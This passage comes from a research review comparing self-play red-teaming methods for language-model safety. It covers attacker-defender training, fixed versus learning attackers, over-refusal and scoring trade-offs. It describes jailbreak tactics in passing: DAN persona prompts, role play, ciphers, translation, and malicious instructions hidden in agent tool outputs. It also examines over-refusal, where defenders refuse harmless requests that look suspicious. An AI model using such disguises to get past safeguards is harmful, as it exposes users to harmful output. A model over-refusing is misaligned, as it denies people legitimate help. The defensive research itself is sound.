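Liu and colleagues saw something similar with Llama-3.1-8B. Its attacker refused to rewrite 25.3% of sampled prompts, compared with at most 0.11% for their three Qwen models. They attribute the difference to Llama's existing tendency to refuse, and Wen and colleagues also found that an untrained Llama often refuses to write attacks. The shared weights may therefore not be the main cause.

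La Malfa and colleagues tested separating the roles by freezing a Qwen model and training a small set of added weights for each role. Against the same untrained model, their attackers' success rate was about 15% higher than Self-RedTeam's. Self-RedTeam's results may therefore understate what self-play can do with a stronger attacker.

### The comparison with a fixed set

The table below compares Defender-Only, which trains on a fixed set of prompts, with self-play when both also use the supervised data. All figures are percentages. WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak contain disguised harmful requests, and DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts tell the model to act as a persona without rules. The abliterated Llama lacks its original safety behaviour. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers over a reference model's on ordinary requests.

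| Base model | Training | WildGuardTest attack success | WildJailbreak attack success | DAN attack success | WildJailbreak benign compliance | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fixed set | 12.2 | 50.5 | 10.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Self-play | 8.0 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 96.9 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed set | 20.2 | 56.6 | 21.4 | 99.2 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-play | 17.9 | 48.9 | 22.2 | 97.9 | 34.9 |
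| Qwen2.5-3B | Fixed set | 30.0 | 65.5 | 32.8 | 98.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-play | 24.5 | 53.9 | 33.0 | 96.6 | 21.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed set | 10.2 | 25.9 | 23.0 | 94.1 | 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-play | 9.4 | 21.4 | 23.9 | 93.6 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, abliterated | Fixed set | 25.1 | 43.2 | 45.2 | 89.4 | 14.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, abliterated | Self-play | 13.8 | 24.0 | 39.6 | 80.6 | 16.3 |

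For Qwen2.5-14B, self-play removes about a third of the remaining harmful answers on WildGuardTest and about a quarter on WildJailbreak. It makes no real difference on DAN. Benign compliance falls by 1.9 points, and the AlpacaEval win rate rises by 2.6.

The safety gains on WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak appear in all the other models too, but their size varies a lot. They are largest for the abliterated Llama and smallest for the official Llama, at 0.8 points on WildGuardTest and 4.5 on WildJailbreak. DAN again shows no improvement, except in the abliterated model. Benign compliance is lower with self-play in all five results, so none is a Pareto improvement. AlpacaEval scores rise again only in the abliterated model and fall slightly in the other three.

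With supervised data, self-play has mixed results on HarmBench's 1,500 ready-made attacks, which come from 15 methods. Self-play lowers attack success from 19.3% to 17.8% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 26.0% to 22.1% for the abliterated Llama, but raises it slightly for Qwen2.5-7B and the official Llama.

The June 2025 version of the paper reported a 65.5% improvement on WildJailbreak, much larger than any in the table. That figure matches the drop in the abliterated model's attack success from 69.5% with fixed-set training and no supervised data to 24.0% with self-play and supervised data. Attack success is 44% lower with self-play than with fixed-set training when both use supervised data, and 23% lower when neither does.

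Self-play's safety advantage over the fixed set is generally larger without the supervised data. On WildJailbreak, attack success falls from 59.4% with the fixed set to 31.8% with self-play for Qwen2.5-7B, from 68.1% to 51.0% for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 34.5% to 14.0% for the official Llama. All three gaps are wider than with supervised data. Self-play also does better on HarmBench's ready-made attacks in these three models and the abliterated one. However, the drop in benign compliance on WildJailbreak under self-play also grows for two models, to 4.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 10 points for the official Llama.

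Without the supervised data, helpfulness falls sharply in both arms. These are the AlpacaEval win rates, in percent:

| Base model | Before training | Fixed set | Self-play | Self-play without private reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.4 | 22.9 | 20.7 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.1 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 19.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7 | 21.9 | 17.7 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, abliterated | 19.2 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 13.7 |

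Qwen2.5-14B follows the same pattern on IFEval, a test of exact instruction-following. Its score falls from 80.4% to 68.5% with the fixed set and 69.1% with self-play, and supervised data raises both to about 74%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, change by only a few tenths of a point.

The last column of the table suggests that much of the lost helpfulness comes from the private-reasoning format rather than the safety training. Self-play without that format keeps most of the original win rate, even with no supervised data. In the abliterated model, both arms that used the format without supervised data also produced answers about a quarter as long as the original model's. Wen and colleagues likewise found that requiring their defender to use the format harmed its general abilities, and they dropped the requirement for that role.

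### What was in the fixed set

Liu and colleagues' Defender-Only arm, which they describe as training against static attacks, apparently never trained the model on a disguised prompt. The training prompts were WildJailbreak's plain harmful and plain harmless requests, which only the attacker disguised, and Defender-Only has no attacker. A self-play defender received a disguised prompt in half of its rounds. The two arms' prompts therefore differ in at least two ways: whether any are disguised, and whether the disguises adapt to the defender. Self-play without supervised data also took about 45% longer to train.

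The disguise in the training attacks could explain these results on its own. Self-play's clearest gains are on the disguised requests in WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak, and the WildJailbreak test prompts are disguised versions of the kind of request used as seeds. On WildGuardTest's undisguised requests, the two arms with supervised data differ by at most 1.3 points for the four smaller models.

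The training curves fit this explanation too. The Defender-Only models quickly reached near-perfect harmlessness on their training prompts and then had little left to learn from them. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had overfitted to a static set of attacks. That may be true, but models would quickly learn all they could from a set of plain requests whether or not a changing set would solve the problem.

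WildJailbreak's training data also includes ready-made disguised prompts, both harmful and harmless. A Defender-Only arm that used these would be a much stronger baseline. A closer control would save every attack from a self-play run and use them to train a fresh copy of the starting model in the same order. The new defender would train on the same attacks, but they would not be adapted to its current weaknesses. If it did as well as the self-play defender, developers could generate the attacks once and reuse them.

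Evidence from a much larger system favours changing attacks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that OpenAI's self-play training made defenders more robust to attacks held out from training than training against frozen attackers did. They tested direct prompt injections, in which a user's message tries to override the developer's instructions, so the result may not carry over to harmful requests.

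### Does self-play find more varied attacks?

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker alone against a defender that never changes. An attacker trained this way can keep succeeding with the same attacks, and this one soon settled on a few, as Perez and colleagues' question-writer had. In self-play, an attack stops working once the defender learns to resist it. The self-play attacks were 21.8% more diverse than the lone attacker's, measured by how far apart they were in meaning.

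A second analysis used GPT-4o to sort about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 published tactics. The attacker trained alone used a single tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed context, in 86.3% of its attacks. Self-play's most common tactic accounted for 29.8%. Liu and colleagues summarise each distribution by its entropy, where $p_i$ is the share of attacks that use tactic $i$:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

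The quantity $2^H$ is the number of equally common tactics that would give the same entropy. It was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for the attacker trained alone.

Self-play's attacks are clearly more varied, but five of the 35 tactics still made up 99% of them. None of the five was persona role-play, which is what DAN tests. This may partly explain why self-play helped so little on DAN.

The attacker trained alone also preserved the seed's intent poorly. Its rewritten prompts kept the seed's label only about half the time, the same score an attacker would get by making every prompt harmful. Ignoring the seeds may explain some of its lack of variety.

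Liu and colleagues use perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, as evidence that self-play finds new attacks. The starting model's perplexity was 8.6 on its own prompts and 20.0 on the trained attackers' prompts, or 24.7 with supervised data. But strange wording also raises perplexity, and the question about a Cambodian prophecy is hardly a cleverer attack than the original.

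Wen and colleagues argue that diversity alone does not show that attacks are effective, so they measured effectiveness by pairing attackers and defenders from different stages of MAGIC's training. The attacker improved at first, but getting past the defender then became increasingly hard.

In Liu and colleagues' results, more varied attacks didn't always lead to a lower attack success rate against the defender. Self-play without private reasoning produced the least diverse attacks of their self-play variants. Yet in the abliterated Llama it cut attack success on WildJailbreak to 6.2%, compared with 53.6% for self-play with private reasoning and no supervised data. Much of that reduction probably came from over-refusal, since the model complied with only 47.0% of benign requests.

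The attacker trained alone was not paired with a defender that was learning, so the diversity comparison doesn't measure how much worse a defender would do if trained on its narrower attacks. To measure this, researchers could train two identical defenders, one on each attacker's saved attacks, with the same number of attacks for each, and test both on the same unfamiliar prompts.

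## How much of the safety gain needs an attacker that keeps learning?

Most of the safety gain remains without an attacker that keeps learning, at least in the clearest published test on a chat model. Paulus and colleagues trained one defender against an attacker that kept learning, and another against an attacker that rewrote prompts without learning. Training against the fixed attacker produced 82 to 99% of the drop in attack success that training against the learning attacker did, depending on the test set. A later experiment with a tool-using agent gave lower shares, 69% and 79% on two test sets. Because both fixed attackers wrote disguised prompts, these experiments test whether the attacker has to adapt as the defender improves, which Liu and colleagues' comparison could not.

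### How AdvGame works

Paulus and colleagues call their attacker-defender game AdvGame. The attacker knows whether each seed prompt is harmful or harmless, but the defender sees only the rewritten prompt. The researchers give the two roles separate weights, arguing that a model that can write harmful attacks on request is bound to be unsafe as a defender.

On harmful prompts, AdvGame trains the defender to deflect, which means engaging with the subject and offering safe, related information. The judge model is instructed to score a good deflection 8 to 10 out of 10 and a flat refusal 3 to 5. In Self-RedTeam, a flat refusal of a harmful prompt earns the highest possible reward.

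Paulus and colleagues also think that Self-RedTeam's zero-sum rewards make the attacker's job too easy. A prompt that makes the defender output gibberish would count as a win, since gibberish is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. In AdvGame the attacker has a separate goal, which is to make the defender comply with harmful seeds and deflect harmless ones, and gibberish does neither.

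The attacker begins each round by writing two versions of the seed. A version that strays from the seed's meaning cannot win. The defender writes two answers to each faithful version, and the judge compares each pair and picks the better answer. The judge then compares the winning answers from the two versions to decide which version was the better attack.

Both models learn from these choices by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs only a winner and a loser. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the defender's loss is

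$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta=0.1$. Before training, both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5\approx 0.69$. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 10 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 10, the bracket becomes 20 and the loss falls to about 0.13.

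The prompts and answers in each round come from averaged versions of the two models, not the newest versions. Each averaged version uses a running average of that model's weights over recent steps, which smooths out sudden changes. The averaged versions are also the final models.

The table gives the main results in percentages. The HarmBench and WildGuardTest columns cover only disguised requests.

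| Model | Training | HarmBench attack success | WildJailbreak attack success | DAN attack success | WildGuardTest attack success | WildJailbreak benign compliance | XSTest benign compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 38.6 | 100.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 22.0 | 98.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 94.4 | 81.2 |
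| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 25.0 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 29.7 | 98.8 | 84.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 9.8 | 72.8 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 42.0 | 2.1 | 69.9 | 88.0 |

For Qwen, AdvGame removes most harmful answers on all four test sets, with a modest drop in compliance. The Llama results are more uneven. Attack success on DAN barely falls, and the model stops answering more than a quarter of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to the Llama attacker, which they think covers too few of the harmless prompts that look like attacks.

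AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam is little evidence of the value of a learning attacker, because both systems have one. A more relevant comparison is with RR and LAT, two single-model methods that change a model's internal representations and don't use a language model as the attacker. On 8-billion-parameter Llama models, RR and LAT score 7.3% and 7.0% on HarmBench's disguised requests, against AdvGame's 7.4%, and 6.9% and 5.8% on WildJailbreak, against 6.4%. On DAN they score 1% and 0%, against 42%. AdvGame's advantage is in usefulness. It scores 41.0 on ArenaHard, where a judge rates answers to difficult requests, compared with 22.1 and 20.7. The single-model methods started from Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1, though Paulus and colleagues say the two behave similarly on most tests.

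### Why an ideal defender would not need a learning attacker

Suppose the defender could choose its answer to every possible prompt independently. Paulus and colleagues observe that its objective then separates into one problem per prompt, and that none of these problems depends on the attacker. For a rewritten prompt $x$ that comes from seed $s$ of class $c$ (harmful or harmless), the best policy is

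$$\pi^*(y\mid c,s,x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(c,s,x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $R$ is the defender's reward. The attacker only decides how often each prompt turns up. If one attacker sends prompt A nine times out of ten and another sends it once in ten, the best answer to A is the same for both.

With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, a fixed attacker that sent every possible prompt at least occasionally would produce the same defender as one that kept learning. Any benefit from the attacker's learning therefore has to come from the limits on data and model flexibility in real training.

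A learning attacker could help in three ways. First, a run of at most 1,000 steps with 32 seeds per step covers perhaps 64,000 rewritten prompts, and a learning attacker can use more of them on prompts that the defender still gets wrong. Second, a single set of weights has to handle every prompt, so fixing one answer can spoil another, and the mix of prompts affects which errors training removes. Third, a learning attacker may find kinds of prompts that a fixed attacker would almost never write.

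The separation is also not quite exact for the defender that Paulus and colleagues train, because it has to infer the seed from the rewritten prompt, whereas the ideal defender in the formula is given the seed. If half of all seeds are harmful, and the attacker turns 3% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones into the same question about burglar alarms, that question has a harmful origin 75% of the time, so deflecting it may be the better policy. If the two percentages were reversed, answering it might be better. The attacker therefore influences the best answer to an ambiguous prompt, but there is no reason to expect its mix of harmful and harmless intent to match the mix among real users.

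A learning attacker can also make coverage worse. *DACE* (2026) describes a feedback loop in standard joint training, in which the attacker settles on a few high-reward strategies, the defender trains on those, and the resulting defender pushes the attacker back towards them. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, report similar narrowing in AdvGRPO, a joint-training system from Microsoft. They tried two techniques that keep the attacker's word choice more random, but neither restored much variety in its strategies. They suspect that this lack of variety explains their defender's weakness on DAN.

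### What AdvGame loses with a fixed attacker

We therefore need experiments to tell whether the attacker's learning helps. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, Paulus and colleagues removed the attacker's learning from AdvGame and, separately, other parts of the method. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The last column gives each version's improvement over the untrained model as a share of full AdvGame's improvement.

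| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 0% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 100% |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 82–99% |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 60–65% |
| No averaged weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 33–43% |

On WildJailbreak, full AdvGame lowers attack success by 61.1 points and the fixed-attacker version lowers it by 53.0, which is 87% as much. The fixed-attacker version achieves 99% of the full version's reduction on HarmBench and 82% on DAN.

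Paulus and colleagues read the same numbers differently. They take the worse safety with a fixed attacker as a sign that training the attacker makes the attacks more varied and challenging. The benefit does look larger as a share of the harmful answers that remain with a fixed attacker. A learning attacker nearly halves them on WildJailbreak and removes about a third on DAN, though it makes almost no difference on HarmBench. Halving the remaining failures could be well worth the effort for a developer who has already done the rest of the training. But most of AdvGame's advantage over the untrained model clearly doesn't come from the learning attacker.

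How the defender learns matters more in these tests than whether the attacker keeps learning. Having the judge score each answer separately raises attack success well above the fixed-attacker level on all three test sets, even though the reward curves look better during training. Paulus and colleagues think the models learn to exploit errors in the separate scores. Generating data from the latest weights instead of averaged ones does even more damage.

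A version of AdvGame that uses GRPO supports the same conclusion. Its attacker keeps learning, but the judge scores answers separately and the latest models generate the data. Its attack success rates are 14.9% on HarmBench, 22.3% on WildJailbreak and 31.7% on DAN, all higher than for DPO with a fixed attacker. But these effects depend on one another. Averaged weights help the DPO version greatly, while generating data with them in the GRPO version raises attack success on WildJailbreak from 22.3% to 55.6%. Fixing the attacker might also reduce safety by more, or less, in a different system.

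Although the attacker is fixed, it is instructed to be creative and keeps producing new rewrites throughout training. The result is therefore no evidence that a static list of prompts would do as well. Paulus and colleagues don't report a version in which the defender trains on the plain seeds with the same judge and the same loss, so we can't tell how much of the 82 to 99% comes from the rewriting and how much from DPO, the judge and the reward for deflection.

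The fixed-attacker results also don't include benign compliance. General usefulness hardly changes, with an ArenaHard score of 61.8 for the fixed attacker and 61.3 for full AdvGame. But an attacker that never improves may be poor at making harmless prompts look suspicious, and Wen and colleagues found that training against a frozen attacker could make their defender overcautious.

The remaining gap could also be due to chance. Paulus and colleagues give one figure per version and no measure of variation between training runs. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-7B defender three times in each of four versions of AdvGRPO. The standard deviation of attack success was between 5 and 17 points on WildJailbreak, depending on the version, and between 4 and 6 on DAN. The learning attacker's advantage in AdvGame is 8.1 points on WildJailbreak and 4.7 on DAN. AdvGRPO may be more variable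 than AdvGame because it uses GRPO, which Paulus and colleagues found less stable than DPO, but a difference of this size from single runs is still weak evidence.

### A larger benefit for tool-using agents

The attacker's learning makes a bigger difference in *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The defender is Qwen3-8B working as an agent, which calls software tools over several turns to complete a task. The attacker writes the whole task: the user's request, the tool descriptions and the information the tools return. Any of these can contain a malicious instruction or misleading content.

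A judge model gives the defender one point for staying safe and one for doing the legitimate part of the task, and takes away a point for each failure. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average score over several attempts. Before the game starts, the attacker learns to write tasks by training on about 20,000 examples, half of them adversarial. In the fixed-attacker arm, its training ends there, but it still writes new tasks for the defender.

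These are the attack success rates, in percent, on two sets of agent tasks:

| Training | Agent-SafetyBench | MCP Security Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 60.4 |
| Fixed attacker | 31.0 | 38.6 |
| Learning attacker | 22.9 | 32.9 |
| Learning attacker with task weighting | 17.8 | 31.3 |

Task weighting gives more influence to tasks on which the defender's attempts earn different rewards. The fixed-attacker arm doesn't use it, so the fair comparison is with the version that has a learning attacker but no task weighting. Training against the fixed attacker achieves 69% of that version's improvement on Agent-SafetyBench and 79% on MCP Security Bench.

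Two other tests compare the fixed attacker with only the complete system. On AgentHarm, which measures how far an agent carries out harmful requests, the harm score is 30.0 with the fixed attacker and 6.5 with the complete system. On AgentDojo, which tests agents against malicious instructions hidden in what they read, attack success is nearly the same, at 6.7% and 6.2%.

The reported standard deviations over three runs are at most about 2 points for the four arms in the table, so the gaps between fixed and learning attackers are probably not testing noise. But the untrained model's scores vary by similar amounts, so the three runs could be repeated tests of each trained model rather than separate training runs. The gaps may therefore still partly reflect luck in training.

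The type of reinforcement learning may help explain why the fixed attacker does relatively worse here than in AdvGame. Wang, Wen and colleagues use GRPO, so the defender learns nothing from a task when all its attempts earn the same reward. As the defender improves against a fixed attacker, it will probably learn from fewer and fewer tasks. AdvGame's judge can still prefer one of two safe answers, so the defender can learn even from attacks that fail. OpenAI's GPT-Red experiments also found a benefit from self-play over frozen attackers, and they too involved malicious instructions rather than ordinary harmful questions.

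An attacker that keeps learning also gets stronger, and its strength may matter more than its continual adaptation. During joint training, the agent attacker's success rate against the untrained defender rose from 55.8% to 92.6%. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the attacker's ability affects the result even when every attacker learns. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time against their Qwen2.5-7B defender after it trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker, and 21.2% of the time after it trained against a 14-billion-parameter one. The defender also complied with fewer benign WildJailbreak requests, down from 95.6% to 88.8%.

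To separate the effect of the attacker's strength from that of its continued learning, researchers could freeze the attacker from the end of a joint run and train a new defender against it. If the new defender did as well as the original, developers could train one strong attacker and reuse it. But the new defender might do worse because the final attacker no longer uses the simpler attacks that the original defender learned to resist.

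### Partial evidence from other systems

Two other studies freeze some roles for part of the training, but neither includes an arm in which the attacker stays fixed throughout. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) updates the attacker and defender in turn. The attacker searches for prompts that beat the frozen defender, and the researchers then retrain the defender from its starting weights on the successful attacks.

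After one round, the attacker succeeded on 4 of 100 test goals. This rose to 9 when the attacker learned further against the retrained defender, then fell to 7 when the defender was retrained again. The second round added little by this measure, but it made a much larger difference to Simple Adaptive Attack, a published method outside the training set. Under the stricter of two scoring rules, that method's success rate fell from 100% at the start to 96% after the first round and 38% after the second. The attacker's further learning may have caused the drop to 38%, but so may having more attacks to train on.

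*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn. In the control, only the attacker trains, and its diversity score, on which higher means more varied, falls from 0.588 to 0.156. This lone attacker succeeds more often than the jointly trained one against a weakly defended model (95.1% versus 85.4%), but less often against a better defended one (2.8% versus 6.6%). As in Liu and colleagues' experiments, an attacker produces more varied attacks when its opponent keeps learning. Tan and colleagues did not run the reverse test, training the defender against a frozen attacker.

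## How does the ranking change when over-refusal and helpfulness are counted?

WaltzRL still ranks above a single trained model when over-refusal and helpfulness are counted, but the ranking changes for MAGIC, an attacker-defender game that Wen and colleagues compared with partial versions of the same system. The full version of MAGIC gave more harmful answers to WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests than any partial version did. It also refused the fewest of that dataset's disguised harmless requests and, in the two models for which partial versions were trained, kept nearly all of the base model's general helpfulness. It can rank first or near the bottom, depending on how heavily researchers weigh refusals relative to harmful answers and which prompts they use.

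### Tests of over-refusal and helpfulness

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but milder over-refusal is harder to spot. Any change that makes a model refuse more often tends to lower its attack success rate, even if the model has become no better at recognising harmful requests. Harmless test prompts expose this, but they have to look harmful, because hardly any model refuses an obviously harmless request.

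*OR-Bench* (2024) discusses harmless prompts such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" and a shop owner's question about popular shoplifting methods. It introduces an automatic pipeline that produces such prompts in bulk. Zhang and colleagues test WaltzRL on a hard subset of about 1,000 of the generated prompts and on harmless prompts from FORTRESS.

Most of the attacker-defender studies use XSTest and WildJailbreak instead. XSTest has 250 hand-written harmless prompts, such as a question about how to blow up a balloon. *XSTest* (2023) attributes refusals of these prompts to "lexical overfitting", an oversensitivity to particular words and phrases. WildJailbreak's 250 harmless test prompts look suspicious because they wrap an innocent request in the kind of elaborate framing that people use to get around a model's safeguards, so a model can pass one test and fail the other.

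Refusal tests do not detect a model that answers every harmless prompt but answers badly, so researchers also use general tests of helpfulness, such as AlpacaEval and IFEval. AlpacaEval's win rates correct for judges' preference for longer answers. IFEval needs no judge because its prompts, about 500 in all, give instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. The two tests can give different results. In one of Wen and colleagues' experimental arms, the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 33.7% to 23.5%, while the IFEval score barely changed, from 74.9% to 74.5%.

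A second agent that stays in the deployed system can also reduce helpfulness. In Zhang and colleagues' untrained pair, the feedback agent's interventions lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 37.2% to 32.2%. After joint training, they lowered it only from 35.9% to 35.3%.

### Putting two errors into one score

A Pareto improvement settles a comparison without any weighing, because the better system loses on nothing. Most comparisons are less tidy. For those, Zhang and colleagues use the harmonic mean of two success rates:

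$$F=\frac{2ab}{a+b},\qquad a=1-\text{attack success},\quad b=1-\text{over-refusal}$$

A model that refuses everything has $a=1$ and $b=0$, so its harmonic mean is 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two rates, so a perfect result on one can't make up for a very bad result on the other.

WaltzRL's averages give $a=0.963$ and $b=0.924$, for a score of 0.943. The model trained alone scores 0.896, both with and without Llama Guard 4 attached. Adding Llama Guard 4 reduces harmful answers but increases refusals of harmless requests, and the two changes cancel out in the score. A company running a homework helper might give more weight to the refusals, while one worried about biological weapons might give more weight to the harmful answers.

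When Zhang and colleagues replaced the Dynamic Improvement Reward with a reward for the quality of the revised answer, over-refusal fell from 7.6% to 6.7% but attack success rose from 3.7% to 8.4%. Each version is better on one measure, so they needed the score to choose between them. The original scores higher, 0.943 to 0.924. In a simple weighted sum, the alternative wins only if one percentage point of over-refusal counts for more than five points of attack success.

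### How MAGIC works

Wen and colleagues released MAGIC in February 2026. Before the game begins, its attacker trains on worked examples of strategies including slang, role play, appeals to authority, ciphers and translation. Some of the examples make harmless requests look suspicious.

The two models then take turns learning, 15 steps at a time. On the defender's turn, the attacker writes one version of each seed prompt and the defender learns by comparing four answers to it. On the attacker's turn, the attacker learns by comparing four versions of the same seed. Over time the attacker started to combine strategies. For example, it recast a request for a blog post about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory as a role play and then translated the whole prompt into French.

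Half the seeds are harmless, so the defender has to find out what is being asked underneath the disguise. How sure it needs to be before answering depends on the reward. Suppose a prompt is harmful with probability $p$, given everything the defender can read in it, and the defender can only refuse or comply fully. With MAGIC's weights of 1 for harm and 0.5 for refusal, the average rewards are

$$\text{refuse: } 1.5p+0.5(1-p)=0.5+p$$

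$$\text{comply: } -1.5p+1.5(1-p)=1.5-3p$$

Refusing earns more whenever $p$ is above 0.25, so the reward can favour refusing a prompt that is more than twice as likely to be harmless as harmful. WaltzRL's simpler reward of 1 or 0 puts this threshold at 0.5. Wen and colleagues also count answers that MAGIC's judge model, Qwen3Guard, labels "controversial" as harmful, which further favours caution.

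### What each part of MAGIC contributes

The table compares full MAGIC with three partial versions, all trained from Qwen2.5-7B. Figures are percentages.

| Version | WildJailbreak attack success | WildJailbreak benign compliance | XSTest benign compliance | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
| No game | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 34.5 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
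| Learning attacker, no head start | 8.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 28.2 |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

The no-game defender trains alone on plain requests. The frozen attacker has its head start but gets no further training. The version without a head start uses an ordinary chat model as the attacker. Wen and colleagues describe this attacker as having no dedicated attack training, but it does learn during the game, so this version is also joint training.

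The no-game and frozen-attacker versions have the same attack success rate, so by that measure an attacker adds nothing. But the defender trained alone refuses half of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. Wen and colleagues explain that its training included no harmless prompts that looked like attacks, so it defaulted to refusing. Much of its apparent safety on this dataset may come from treating disguise itself as a sign of danger.

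That defender does not over-refuse in general. It answers 99.6% of XSTest's prompts and has the highest AlpacaEval win rate in the table. Ordinary users seldom phrase an innocent question like a jailbreak, so many would not notice the over-refusal. For Qwen2.5-7B, single-agent safety fine-tuning did well on everything except harmless requests that resemble attacks.

Comparing the frozen-attacker version of MAGIC with the full version isolates the effect of the attacker's learning. This learning did not make the defender safer, as attack success on WildJailbreak was 7.1 points higher. It did make the defender more useful, raising XSTest compliance by 13.3 points and the AlpacaEval win rate by 9.7, to within half a point of the base model's. In AdvGame, a learning attacker did improve safety, but without compliance figures for its fixed-attacker arm, we can't check whether the two systems'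 results conflict.

Without the head start, training against the learning attacker produces a more cautious defender, with lower attack success and lower scores on the other three measures. Wen and colleagues think this is because an attacker with no head start disguises harmless prompts less well, so the defender gets less practice at telling them from real attacks.

Llama-3.1-8B shows a similar pattern with a much wider gap. With a frozen attacker, WildJailbreak attack success is 2.8% and benign compliance is 68.0%. With full MAGIC, they are 28.1% and 95.6%. Training against the frozen attacker did more damage to this model, lowering its AlpacaEval win rate from 24.2% to 9.3% and its IFEval score from 73.6% to 60.4%. Full MAGIC kept the win rate nearly unchanged at 24.1% and raised the IFEval score to 76.2%.

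MAGIC's good helpfulness results do not hold for the largest model tested, Qwen2.5-14B. Full MAGIC cut WildJailbreak attack success from 58.3% to 7.6%, but XSTest compliance fell from 93.6% to 88.8% and the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 38.1% to 31.0%. The ablation covers only the two smaller models, so it's unclear whether the partial versions would have lost more on the 14B model.

### Which version wins?

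Applying Zhang and colleagues' formula to Wen and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B gives a different winner for each of three reasonable choices of test prompts:

| Version | WildJailbreak for both errors | WildJailbreak attacks, XSTest compliance | Four attack sets, both compliance sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No game | 0.63 | **0.93** | 0.84 |
| Frozen attacker | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Learning attacker, no head start | **0.90** | 0.90 | 0.92 |
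| Full MAGIC | 0.88 | 0.87 | **0.94** |

For full MAGIC, the first column uses $a=1-0.198=0.802$ and $b=0.968$, which gives $2(0.802)(0.968)/1.770\approx 0.88$. Three of the four versions are within 0.02 of one another, and full MAGIC is third. When XSTest replaces WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, the defender trained alone moves from last to first.

The last column averages attack success over the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, WildGuardTest, DAN and HarmBench, and compliance over WildJailbreak and XSTest. Full MAGIC ranks first, although its average attack success, 8.0%, is still the highest of the four. WildJailbreak is its weakest test, and on the broader set its lead in compliance outweighs a smaller deficit in safety. This is probably the fairest of the three comparisons because it depends least on a single dataset.

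The paper's figures are inconsistent, which adds to the uncertainty. For the no-game version's attack success rate on WildJailbreak, the summary table gives 12.7%, but the full ablation table in the appendix gives 2.4%. Using the lower figure only raises the score in the first column from 0.63 to 0.66. The discrepancy for Llama matters more because it affects which version ranks first. With the ablation's figures, full MAGIC scores 0.82 on WildJailbreak, behind the version without a head start at 0.90. The paper's main results give full MAGIC an attack success rate of 14.7% instead of 28.1%, and compliance of 96.8%, which would raise its score to 0.91 and put it first.

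Even with the test prompts fixed, the winner depends on the relative weight of the two errors. Let $k$ be the weight of one percentage point of over-refusal, with a point of attack success weighing 1. The total cost is

$$\text{attack success}+k\times\text{over-refusal}$$

On the WildJailbreak figures for Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty is $8.0+12.4k$ for the version without a head start, $12.7+8.4k$ for the frozen-attacker version and $19.8+3.2k$ for full MAGIC. The version without a head start has the lowest penalty when $k$ is below about 1.18, the frozen-attacker version between 1.18 and 1.37, and full MAGIC above 1.37. A modest change in the weight given to refusals can therefore put any of the three first.

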